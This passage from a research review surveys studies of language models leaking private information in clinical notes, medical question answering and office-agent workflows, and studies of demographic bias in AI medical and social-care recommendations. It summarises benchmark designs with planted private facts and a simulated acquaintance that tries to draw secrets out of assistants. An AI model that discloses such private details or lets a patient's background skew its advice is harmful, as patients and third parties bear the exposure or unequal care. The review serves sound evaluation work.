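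Clinical notes also contain repeated text because doctors often copy from one visit to the next. In Ronaghi and colleagues' data, patients had an average of 14 notes each. Among the copied passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Small edits between visits do little to prevent this repetition from increasing memorization. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that an altered duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, and that standard methods for removing duplicates leave altered ones in place. The diagnoses that Ronaghi and colleagues recovered may well have appeared many times in the training text.

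Li and colleagues showed that longer training increases copying. Ronaghi and colleagues tested their model after its third pass through the data, but its error on new patients' notes was lowest after the first pass and rose during the next two. The model might have leaked less if training had stopped after one pass. Balachandran's models, by contrast, were trained on only about 15.5% of their training collection.

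The number of passes through the training data cannot fully explain retention, because Stibbe and colleagues' models retained little even though their training settings imply hundreds of passes. Those models had about 50 million parameters, compared with roughly 9 billion for Ronaghi and colleagues' model. Size has a clear effect in some of Li and colleagues' results. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron, a medical model, copied from clinical guidelines in 21.8% of cases, about twice the rate of the 7-billion-parameter version. The small models' weak retention may therefore be a poor guide to how much a large model would retain from the same coded records.

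The kind of access an attacker has also affects the risk. Membership inference and the canary test require the probabilities that a model assigns to possible tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. Ronaghi and colleagues' test needs only the generated text, but they ran it on a model that only continues documents. A hospital would more likely give its staff a version further trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Ronaghi and colleagues point out that this training could make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, or more likely to answer a direct request for a patient's diagnosis.

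## Tests with private information placed in the prompt or retrieved documents

To measure leaks, researchers put a private fact in the prompt or retrieved documents, for example in a transcript or a set of records, and give the model an ordinary task that does not require disclosing it. They then check whether the fact appears in the output. Most of these tests involve no attacker, unlike the 81 scenarios in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, where the prompt directly requests a disclosure that would break privacy law.

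This design largely avoids the main difficulty of extraction tests. If researchers add an invented cousin, Peter, who takes anxiety medication, to a transcript, and Peter turns up in the patient's notes, the model must have taken him from the transcript. However, the leak rate depends heavily on what the researchers plant. A model has little reason to mention a colleague's politics in a note about knee pain, but good reason to mention that a patient has no refrigerator when asked how the patient should store an injection.

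### Other people's secrets in clinical notes

Chim and colleagues tested the step in which an automatic note-taking tool turns a transcribed consultation into a clinical note. They started with ten consultations from a public research collection, written by medical experts or acted out by volunteers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each consultation 42 times, each time adding a private fact about a third person. The versions covered every combination of six relationships, such as child, friend or colleague, and seven topics, such as stigmatised illness, political views and sex life. None of the added facts was relevant to the patient's care.

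Six models wrote notes from the resulting 420 transcripts. The basic prompt only asked for a clinical note. Chim and colleagues then added a privacy instruction, a format instruction, or both. The privacy instruction was to include only information relevant to the patient's care. The format instruction was to use the four standard sections (the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan). The table gives the percentage of notes with a detected leak.

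| Model | Free format, no privacy instruction | Free format, with instruction | Four sections, no privacy instruction | Four sections, with instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 22 | 27 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 8 | 26 | 9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 28 | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 36 | 33 | 24 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 6 | 20 | 7 |

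Leak rates ranged from 7% to 36% without the privacy instruction and from 2% to 33% with it. The instruction reduced the average rate from 24% to 14%, but its effect varied greatly between models. In free format, the rate fell by 18 points for the larger Llama model and by three points for the larger Mixtral model.

Many of these leaks did not identify anyone. Chim and colleagues called a leak specific if the sentence also gave the third person's name or relationship to the patient. Specific leaks fell from about 15% of notes to about 7% with the privacy instruction. The effect was consistent across all ten original consultations, which is stronger evidence than the number of transcripts because the 42 versions of each consultation share most of their text. For the same reason, Chim and colleagues treated the sample size as ten in their statistical tests.

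The detector's errors have little effect on the average leak rates. 86% of its flags were correct, and it caught an estimated 84% of leaks. Multiplying the number of flags by 0.86 and dividing by 0.84 gives the number of real leaks, so the false alarms and missed leaks nearly cancel. This may not hold for the lowest rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 2% is about eight notes, and a few false alarms could make up much of that.

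The four-section format reduced leaks for some of the open models but increased them for both Claude models when there was no privacy instruction. Chim and colleagues suggest that the section for the patient's own account invites details about family and social life. In a small follow-up analysis, only the Claude models put a larger share of their leaks in that kind of section when they used the format. Across all models, facts about health and lifestyle leaked most often and facts about sex life least often, perhaps because another person's illness seems more relevant to a medical record.

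Chim and colleagues chose their models in late 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Measured leak rates for newer note-writing models are hard to find. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, raises the same concern about relatives and friends whom patients mention in passing. It also notes that these tools often produce a full transcript or recording, which a lawyer could request in a malpractice case. That transcript or recording would still include a friend's illness even if it had been removed from the note.

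### Leaking a fact after calling it inappropriate to share

Chim and colleagues also asked each model whether it was acceptable for a clinician to share this type of information about this person through the patient's health record. The correct answer was always no, and the models gave it between 83% and 100% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly every time, yet 6% to 20% of its notes contained leaks. The larger Llama model scored lowest on these questions but leaked the least of the four open models.

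Writing a note is harder than answering the direct question. The question is only about the private fact, but to write a note the model has to identify that fact in a long conversation while also recording everything important. A good score on privacy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will protect privacy in its work.

Occasionally a note contained both private information and a disclaimer that it had been left out. One note described the mental health concerns of "Lisa from accounting" in the same sentence as a disclaimer that they were irrelevant and not included. These cases made up at most about 1% of any model's notes in the main experiment.

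Such disclaimers led Chim and colleagues to let the models put miscellaneous material in a section called "Other", which a simple program then deleted. With this step and the privacy instruction, 6% to 14% of notes contained leaks, compared with 7% to 21% with the instruction alone in the same format. The notes remained about as complete as before.

Having the model write a note and then edit it in a separate step worked better still, but only with the right wording. When the request was to keep only information relevant to the patient's care, 2% to 6% of the edited notes contained leaks. When the request was to "preserve privacy", 12% to 33% did. With this vaguer request, models tended to make the private fact less specific instead of removing it, for example by changing "his mother" to "a family member". Even an explicit request to remove all references to other people worked less well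 than the request about relevance.

Editing also removed useful content. Chim and colleagues measured completeness as the share of facts from an expert-edited reference note that the model's note supported. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completeness fell from 82% to 69% after editing for relevance and to 67% after the vaguer request. Because the vaguer request left far more leaks, the loss of content alone cannot explain the gain in privacy.

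### Answering medical questions from a patient's records

In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions using passages from a patient's history. They took published case reports and had a language model add sensitive facts of four kinds: stigmatised behaviour, mental health, social circumstances such as homelessness, and quasi-identifiers (details, such as a prominent job, that could help identify someone without naming them). They used another prompt to generate a question that a patient or clinician might ask, and that would be best answered by taking the added fact into account. The model being tested received the question and the passages, as if a retrieval system had found exactly the right documents.

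A good answer had to use the private fact without stating it. In one example, a patient lives in a car and has nowhere to refrigerate injections. The discreet answer recommends storing the medication properly, while the leaking answer mentions the car.

Guan and colleagues measured leakage as both the share of planted facts disclosed and the share of answers that disclosed at least one. They also scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 5, using a marking scheme based on a reference answer. The table gives results for the 738 test questions.

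| Model | Answers with a leak, no privacy instruction | Answers with a leak, with instruction | Usefulness, no instruction | Usefulness, with instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.89 | 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.71 | 4.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.3% | 74.1% | 4.19 | 4.06 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.54 | 4.48 |
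| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Med42-v2-70B (medical) | 89.2% | 83.6% | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical) | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.87 | 3.71 |

The privacy instruction worked mainly on quasi-identifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed 36.1% of them without the instruction and 6.2% with it. Its disclosure of mental health facts fell only from 88.3% to 61.1%, and most of its answers still leaked something. A hospital that checked only for quasi-identifiers would greatly overestimate how well the instruction worked.

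Medical specialisation did not improve privacy. The fairest comparison is between Med42-v2-70B and Llama 3 70B, the general model family Med42 is based on. Med42 gave more useful answers but leaked private information slightly more often without the privacy instruction and clearly more often with it. Its additional training may have made it better at using a patient's circumstances without teaching it when to leave them out.

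These rates are much higher than those for clinical notes, partly because Guan and colleagues made the planted facts useful for answering the question. The disclosures may also not all be leaks. If the patient asks the question and nobody else sees the answer, mentioning the car only repeats what the patient already knows. Under contextual integrity, the disclosure becomes a violation when the answer reaches someone who should not know, such as a relative who reads the discharge instructions. The benchmark mainly measures how explicitly a model repeats sensitive facts.

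The detector, a small model trained to decide whether an answer implies a given fact, also overstated the leak rates. Guan and colleagues had people label 350 of the answers. The detector found leaks in 63.7% of them, while the human raters found leaks in 47.3%. The detector caught about 91% of the leaks that the raters found, which implies that it also flagged roughly 40% of the answers they considered clean.

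The detector's errors varied enough between models to change their ranking. It flagged leaks in 80% of the sampled answers from Qwen 3.6 but only 28% of those from GPT-5-nano, while the human raters put both at 41%. GPT-5-nano wrote the longest answers, and the detector had to read these in pieces, which may be why it missed so many leaks. GPT-5-nano's lead in the table may therefore come largely from the detector's errors. The human raters did support the comparison between the medical model and Llama, finding leaks in 55% of the medical model's answers and 38% of Llama's, although they labelled only 50 answers from each.

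Shorter answers leaked less private information. With the privacy instruction and a 100-word limit, GPT-5-nano's leak rate fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, and its usefulness score fell from 4.88 to 4.53. Detector errors are unlikely to explain the lower leak rate, because the detector seems to miss more leaks in long answers than in short ones.

Guan and colleagues also fine-tuned Med42-v2-8B on 885 examples of discreet answers. The share of answers with a leak fell from 85.5% to 50.5%, and usefulness rose from 3.87 to 4.25. However, two more training runs with different random starting points gave leak rates of 59.9% and 62.9%. The average of the three runs, about 58%, is a better estimate of what the method achieves. The gain in usefulness may also partly reflect style, because the same procedure produced both the training answers and the reference answers behind the marking scheme.

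Another method, a form of differential privacy, randomly replaced words as the model wrote, which limits how much the output can reveal about the model's original choice of words. It reduced leaks further, to 31.3% of Med42-v2-8B's answers, but usefulness fell to 3.03. The formal privacy guarantee is also weak for a whole answer because the privacy loss adds up with every token.

### Retrieving company and professional records

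Studies of retrieval systems use so many measures that their results are rarely comparable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in these systems, lists metrics ranging from the model's refusal rate to how often the search finds the intended document. A few recent studies do measure how often private records appear in the final output.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an assistant searches sources such as emails, chats and meeting records, then writes to a particular recipient. Each task normally included four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. A language model stood in for the company's software and returned both kinds together. For example, an assistant preparing a message for a negotiation might also find the lowest price its own side would accept.

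The nine models made at least one improper disclosure in between 15.8% and 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only 53% of the information the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and made an improper disclosure in 27.8% of tasks. With a general privacy instruction, its improper disclosure rate fell to 21.3%, but the share of needed information it passed on fell to 81%. When it was instead told to consider the sender, the recipient and the suitability of each item, the two rates were 22.1% and 85%.

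When the simulated user listed the sources to consult without filtering out sensitive ones, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled, and its messages contained less of the needed information.

The overall violation rates combine breaches of personal privacy with breaches of commercial confidentiality. Legal and compliance records made up 22% of the sensitive items, personnel records 16% and financial records 14%.

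The results also show why the number of planted facts matters. GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the individual sensitive items. If each of four items leaked independently with that probability, the share of tasks with at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.112)⁴ ≈ 38%

The actual figure was 27.8%, so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. When Fu and colleagues increased the number of sensitive items from one to twelve and added equally many needed items, the share of tasks with a leak rose while the share of items leaked fell. A study can thus report a higher leak rate per task by planting more items.

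*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the system 29 private details, but the task required only three. Private details appeared in the final output in 43.2% of runs with a single AI agent and 27.2% of runs in which a coordinating agent delegated work to others. But the messages between agents contained unneeded details in 68.8% of runs with several agents. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's entire medical record to another agent.

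El Yagoubi and colleagues count such internal messages as leaks because privacy laws often require organisations to share internally only what a task requires. Someone concerned only with what outsiders see would use the lower figures. Neither set of figures describes ordinary use today, because half the scenarios included an attack and all five models date from 2024.

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that search invented personal records, such as private messages and purchase histories. A language model posing as an acquaintance tried to draw secrets out of an assistant over several turns. The assistants fully revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations, and a privacy instruction reduced this to 5.1%. The search step still retrieved sensitive documents indiscriminately, so privacy depended entirely on what the model wrote. Access controls could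 stop some documents from reaching the model.

### Revealing more detail than allowed

Counting each fact as leaked or not leaked misses partial disclosures. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) measures how much detail an answer reveals. It arranges possible locations, ages, ethnicities and occupations in hierarchies from broad to narrow, for example from North America to the United States, California and San Francisco. Each test gives the model an invented personal profile and a task, usually with a limit on how precisely the answer may describe one attribute.

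Suppose the profile places someone in San Francisco and the answer may reveal nothing more specific than the country. "Based in the United States" is acceptable, but "from California" and "from San Francisco" both break the rule. Let *t* be the most detailed level allowed, *k* the level of the private value and *j* the most detailed level a reader can work out from the answer. The answer breaks the rule when *j* > *t*. The disclosure is exact when *j* = *k* and partial when *t* < *j* < *k*. Fujita and colleagues call partial disclosure semantic leakage.

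Eleven models each answered 16,105 prompts. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found violations in 10.0% of the answers that could break a limit, and 62% of these violations were partial. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the violation rate was 13.7%, and about 54% of the violations were partial. A search for the exact private value would have missed more than 80% of the violations found by either judge.

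In 82% of violations, the answer gave facts from which a reader could infer the attribute, without stating it. For example, one model that was told not to reveal anything about a person's occupation wrote that the person designed "individualized education programs", which identifies a special-education teacher.

The task affected the results more than the choice of model did. Average violation rates, as judged by GPT-4o, ranged from 6.5% to 13.2% across models. Under a complete ban on occupational information, the rate was only 0.2% when the task was to suggest productive habits, but 68.7% when it was to write about the person's career. The second task requires the information that the instruction forbids. Models pointed out such conflicts in only 1.6% of cases and usually disclosed the information anyway. The overall violation rate of 10% therefore depends on how many contradictory tasks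 the benchmark contains.

Judging what a reader could infer is difficult, even for people. The two judges matched human labels on the level of detail for 87% and 82% of outputs, but most outputs contained no violation, which makes high agreement easier. Their F1 scores for detecting violations, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, were only 57% and 62%. When eight human annotators labelled the same ten outputs, pairs of them agreed on the level a reader could infer only 57% of the time.

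### Protected attributes in hiring and loan advice

Some tasks involved giving advice in areas where discrimination law often applies. Fujita and colleagues checked whether the answers revealed the person's age, race or ethnicity when the task did not require it. This happened in 36.3% of hiring recommendations, 34.6% of loan answers and 14.3% of housing recommendations. An answer could count even if it complied with the limit on detail, because even a broad term such as "senior" reveals something about age.

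These figures include many indirect disclosures. Across all the discrimination-sensitive tasks, which also covered education, health and insurance, 24% of answers revealed an attribute. Of those answers, 36% (about 9% of all answers) named the attribute and 62% only implied it, for instance through the length of the person's career. A recommendation that mentions 45 years of experience reveals that the applicant is old, which may be unnecessary, but experience is also a legitimate reason to hire someone.

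How often a model mentions an attribute does not show whether the attribute changed its decisions. Suppose a model writes recommendations for pairs of applicants who are identical except that one is 30 and the other 58. If it mentions every applicant's age but recommends the two groups equally often, the exposure rate is 100% and the net gap is zero. If it never mentions age but recommends 80% of the younger applicants and 60% of the older ones, the exposure rate is zero and the net gap is 20 percentage points. Fujita and colleagues did not test whether changing the attribute changed the advice, so their results cannot show which pattern is closer to the models' behaviour.

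When a model reveals private information unnecessarily, it can contribute to discrimination even if that information did not affect its recommendation. For example, a hiring manager may learn an applicant's age or ethnicity from the recommendation and treat the applicant differently.

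## Paired-patient tests of medical and social-care recommendations

Paired tests can show whether a patient's background changes a model's medical advice. For example, a researcher could invent a 45-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with six hours of lower abdominal pain, a slight fever and normal blood pressure. The researcher asks the model how urgently a doctor should see him, whether he needs further tests, how intensive his treatment should be, and whether he needs a mental health assessment. The researcher then adds that the man is homeless, or that he has a high income, and repeats the questions.

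If the model recommends a CT scan for the wealthy man and no further tests for the homeless one, the difference could be due to chance. Researchers therefore use many cases and compare how often the model recommends a scan for each version. They may compare a label such as "homeless" with another label, such as "high-income", or with an unlabelled control, which is the same case with no social description.

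### Emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published one of the largest of these tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and his co-authors gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

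For other groups, the models tended to recommend more care. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary by a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations much more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when the case did not call for them. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, puts the increase in mental health referrals at six- to sevenfold for some groups. She adds that the main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons and had no support in clinical guidelines. The researchers had also checked the outputs against clinical standards with experts and found that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

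A sixfold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%, which would have very different consequences for a hospital. It is also harder to say who benefits than with a loan, because an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can delay the diagnosis of a physical illness. A net gap in medical recommendations therefore has a clear meaning only if the researcher has decided which answer is better for the patient.

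In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 500 emergency cases that doctors had checked, each in 32 labelled versions and an unlabelled control version. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. It assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several historically marginalised groups. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. How much of that is bias depends on the rate for the unlabelled control, because a model that recommends screening for nearly everyone would also come close to 100% for these labels.

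### Opposite effects for bowel complaints and dizziness

Mental health referrals also varied in a test of gastroenterology cases. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write 100 clinic cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Ten models answered four questions about each case, once without a label and once with each of 33 labels, giving 136,000 answers. The questions were whether the bowel disease was functional (meaning tests find no visible damage), whether the patient needed more tests, whether they needed an endoscopy, and whether to refer them for mental health care.

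The clearest differences were in mental health, which Levartovsky and colleagues report as odds ratios. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Compared with the unlabelled control, the odds ratio for a mental health referral was 1.63 for homeless Black patients, 1.50 for Black transgender women, 1.49 for low-income patients and 1.48 for unemployed patients. An odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that the models referred about 27% of labelled patients if they referred 20% of control patients, or 60% if they referred half of the controls.

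Some of the same researchers found the reverse for dizziness. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented emergency cases, again with 33 labels and an unlabelled control. They asked five questions about each version, ten times each, which gave 2.04 million answers. The models recommended mental health referral less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points), for homeless Black patients (9.1 points) and for homeless patients whose race was not given (7.7 points).

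The two studies used different models and different complaints, and either difference could explain the reversal. The label changed the advice in both studies, but no single correction would work for both complaints. For example, a hospital that adjusted a model to refer fewer homeless patients with bowel trouble could widen the gap for those with dizziness.

Evidence on income and scans is just as mixed. In the *Nature Medicine* study, models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. In the dizziness study, the low-income label raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 points. A study of three Chinese models found no significant difference in recommendations for advanced imaging by income or any other attribute it tested.

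### Insurance and referrals in three Chinese models

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 published teaching cases, with complaints such as chest pain, headache and cough. The study varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, with two options for each, so every case had 32 versions. Each model answered each version 25 times, giving 45,600 answers in total. The researchers compared the models' lists of likely diagnoses with lists prepared by experts.

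Changing the patient's background significantly changed the ranking of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Sex mattered in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two. Apart from the two insurance cases, in which insured patients did better, the changes did not consistently favour any group. Even the statistically significant differences were small, averaging less than half a place in a list of ten across all the diagnoses on the experts' lists.

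The models were more consistent about sending patients to another health facility. They sent insured patients 4.5 percentage points less often than uninsured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Qwen accounted for most of this difference. The gap was only 1.1 points between Han patients and ethnic minorities, and 0.8 points between high-income and low-income patients.

Liu and colleagues interpret the extra referrals as a possible refusal to treat people who might not pay, which they say reflects economic realities in Chinese healthcare. The referrals could be good care if uninsured patients had more need of a specialist, but it is hard to see why they would, since the patients in each comparison had the same illness.

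Some differences favoured groups that are usually at a disadvantage. In an outpatient case of panic attacks, the models listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 53.3% of answers for patients with a primary-school education and 31.8% for university graduates. With Qwen alone, the figures were 98.3% and 30.8%. Where the chance of missing a diagnosis differed by sex or ethnicity, it was generally lower for women and ethnic minorities.

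Liu and colleagues also asked the models to rate statements about patients from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In two cases, the models agreed slightly less with treating pain when the patient was a woman. Average agreement was 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women in one case, and 3.24 for men and 3.07 for women in the other. These differences are statistically significant, but a doctor reading a single answer would be unlikely to notice them.

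### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

McCalla and colleagues found much larger differences when they made the diagnosis uncertain. They wrote 576 clear cases of anorexia nervosa and 576 ambiguous ones, and gave them all to ten models from five developers. In a clear case, the patient might skip most meals, count every calorie and fear gaining weight despite medical warnings. In one ambiguous case, the patient had lost weight and appetite after a stressful event and had become withdrawn, but denied being preoccupied with food. Each case began with a sentence or two giving the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, English proficiency and type of area.

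The models diagnosed anorexia in almost 100% of the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 46.4% of answers for Asian patients, 25.4% for White patients, 15.6% for Black patients and 7.4% for Latine patients. They diagnosed depression in 71% of answers for Latine patients, 62% for Black patients and 24.8% for White patients. Low-income patients were less likely to be diagnosed with anorexia than high-income patients (20.1% against 27.2%).

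McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but this figure is an odds ratio (6.09). Black patients received the diagnosis 62% of the time and White patients 24.8%, so the rate was 2.5 times as high for Black patients, a gap of about 37 percentage points. The odds ratio calculated directly from those two rates is 4.9. The published ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the patient's other attributes and for differences between the language models.

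The higher overall rate of depression diagnoses for Black patients comes entirely from the women. None of the 720 answers about White women gave depression as the diagnosis, and since the groups were the same size, the rate for White men must have been about 50%. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients. The rate for Black women must therefore have been above 74% to bring the overall rate for Black patients to 62%.

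The answer format probably exaggerated these differences, as McCalla and colleagues acknowledge, because the models had to name only the most likely diagnosis. If a model assigns depression a probability of 52% for one patient and 48% for another, and anorexia is the only alternative, it will always diagnose depression in the first patient and never in the second. Even so, a rate of exactly zero for White women across ten models is surprising. An accidental difference in the wording of the cases could also produce such a result, although McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each pair. The result needs replication with newly written cases, especially as most of the models were already old when the study appeared.

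Other studies also link larger differences to uncertainty. Tessler and colleagues found smaller gaps when their dizziness cases contained clearer diagnostic information. Bhansali (2025) tested six models on epilepsy cases, with 480 answers in total, and reports gaps of 45 points in diagnosis and 25 in treatment between the high- and low-income versions. The models got 36% of the diagnoses and 51% of the treatment choices correct, so these cases were clearly difficult for them.

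The overall gap therefore depends heavily on the proportion of ambiguous cases. If a model has a 37-point gap on ambiguous cases and none on clear ones, its overall gap is 37 points in a test with only ambiguous cases, but 3.7 points in a clinic where one case in ten is ambiguous.

### Differences that medicine might support

Uncertainty also makes it harder to separate bias from sound medical reasoning. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 15% of another among patients with a certain complaint. A test result that multiplies the odds of disease by 200 raises the probability to about 96% in one group and 97% in the other. A vague symptom that multiplies the odds by five raises it to about 36% and 47%. A doctor who used the group rates correctly would therefore treat the groups more differently in ambiguous cases than in clear ones, so a larger gap in ambiguous cases does not by itself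 show that a model relies on stereotypes. Researchers also need evidence about how common the disease is in each group.

Childhood obesity is a good example because its prevalence differs between groups. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models through their public websites, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. They described two ten-year-olds in the same prompt, stated that all else was equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. The comparisons covered sex, income, urban or rural residence, and White children paired with Black, Asian or Latino children. Each comparison appeared in six contexts, such as diet, sleep and family history, with and without a risk factor that both children shared. The researchers collected 1,638 answers, including some to prompts about a single child.

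When the children shared a risk factor, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons. They chose the Black child over the White child in 29 of 42, and the Latino child over the White child in 33 of 42. ChatGPT rated Black and White children as equally at risk in every context. The models differed on whether urban or rural children were at greater risk.

Wang and colleagues consider the answers about income epidemiologically defensible, since poverty is one of the best-established risk factors for childhood obesity. In the United States, Black and Hispanic children also have higher obesity rates than White children, but the answers about race are harder to judge because the phrase "all other conditions are equal" is ambiguous. If it covers food, housing, safety and medical care, most of the known reasons for the higher rates no longer apply, and choosing the Black child treats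 race itself as the cause. If it covers only the health details in the prompt, the same answer may reflect national statistics. The choices cannot show how the models interpreted the phrase.

Asking the models to compare two children also encourages them to pick one. A parent would ordinarily ask about a single child, and a model that always chose the Black child in these comparisons might still give both families the same advice. The study therefore measures what the models associate with each group, and its rates can't be compared with flip rates from separate prompts.

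The models' choices were also unstable. Adding the same risk factor to both children is little reason to judge a different child to be at greater risk, yet it changed the models' majority answer across three runs in 81 of 252 comparisons (32%). In comparisons between urban and rural children, it changed the answer in 52%.

*Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* describes a model fine-tuned to read messages from patients with HIV and identify what stops them from taking their medication. Adding a description of the patient's race and gender changed 19% of its answers, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1, so fine-tuning made almost no difference. In 65% of the changes, the fine-tuned model switched to the category "social situation", which is closely linked to HIV stigma. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity may be appropriate, because obstacles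 to treatment can differ with a person's social identity.

Their argument has some force if the answer prompts a nurse to ask about stigma, but less if the model records stigma as the obstacle for a patient who wrote only about the cost of the pills. Similarly, a doctor could defend offering mental health screening more readily to members of a group with high rates of depression, but a recommendation that depended on the group label and ignored the patient's complaint would be hard to justify. A register of defensible differences, like Bellibatlu and colleagues', would have to make this distinction for each decision.

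### Summaries of real social-care records

A model can also influence care without making a recommendation. In England, social workers write long descriptions of older people's needs, and managers may rely on summaries of these descriptions when deciding how quickly to act. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether model-written summaries change with the person's gender.

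Rickman used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped version of each of a set of real records from a London local authority, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman excluded records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, which removed most of the differences that could be medically justified. Four models then summarised both versions of 617 records at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

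Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or individual words. Gemma, a Google model released the same year, showed many:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Difference for men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +5% |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8% |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 | +35% |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 | +59% |

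Overall differences in health terms were modest, but some pairs of summaries differed in ways that could affect care. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version of the same record mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma often described men as having a complex medical history and women as managing well despite their limitations. Rickman checked whether the model had invented illnesses for the men and found only 18 invented medical terms in all the summaries from the four models, so the differences came mainly from leaving out women's health problems.

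If managers prioritize people who sound more ill, these summaries could put women at a disadvantage. Rickman did not test this, and a manager might read the full record or visit the person before deciding.

The contrast between the two models is evidence that summarising care records does not inevitably produce gender bias. However, Llama 3 also corrected the records' spelling and punctuation before the test and wrote the swapped versions. The text may have suited its own style, which could have helped it summarise both versions consistently. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models a council would buy today.

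### Labels, invented cases and chance

Rickman's records mention gender as real documents do, through titles and pronouns. The other tests mostly state the attribute outright. McCalla and colleagues' cases begin by saying that the patient "identifies as Black and lives in an urban area". In a real record, the only clue might be a name, an address or a note that the patient needs an interpreter. An explicit label makes race more prominent, which could increase its influence. It could also make a model more cautious, as ChatGPT's refusal to rank Black and White children suggests. Tests with explicit labels could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect in ordinary records.

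Comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one can also confuse the effect of a particular label with the effect of having any label. Suppose a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients for mental health care, 27% of those labelled White and 28% of those labelled Black. The label "Black" raises referrals by eight percentage points compared with no label, but the gap between Black and White patients is only one point. In the gastroenterology study, homeless patients of every race were more likely to get a referral, which suggests that homelessness had more influence than race.

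Language models helped write the cases in several of the studies, drafting McCalla and colleagues' cases and writing the gastroenterology ones. Experts checked the text, but invented cases tend to be tidier than real notes, which contradict themselves, omit facts and include earlier doctors' opinions. If uncertainty increases bias, tests that use tidy cases could underestimate the bias, while tests that use deliberately ambiguous cases could overestimate it.

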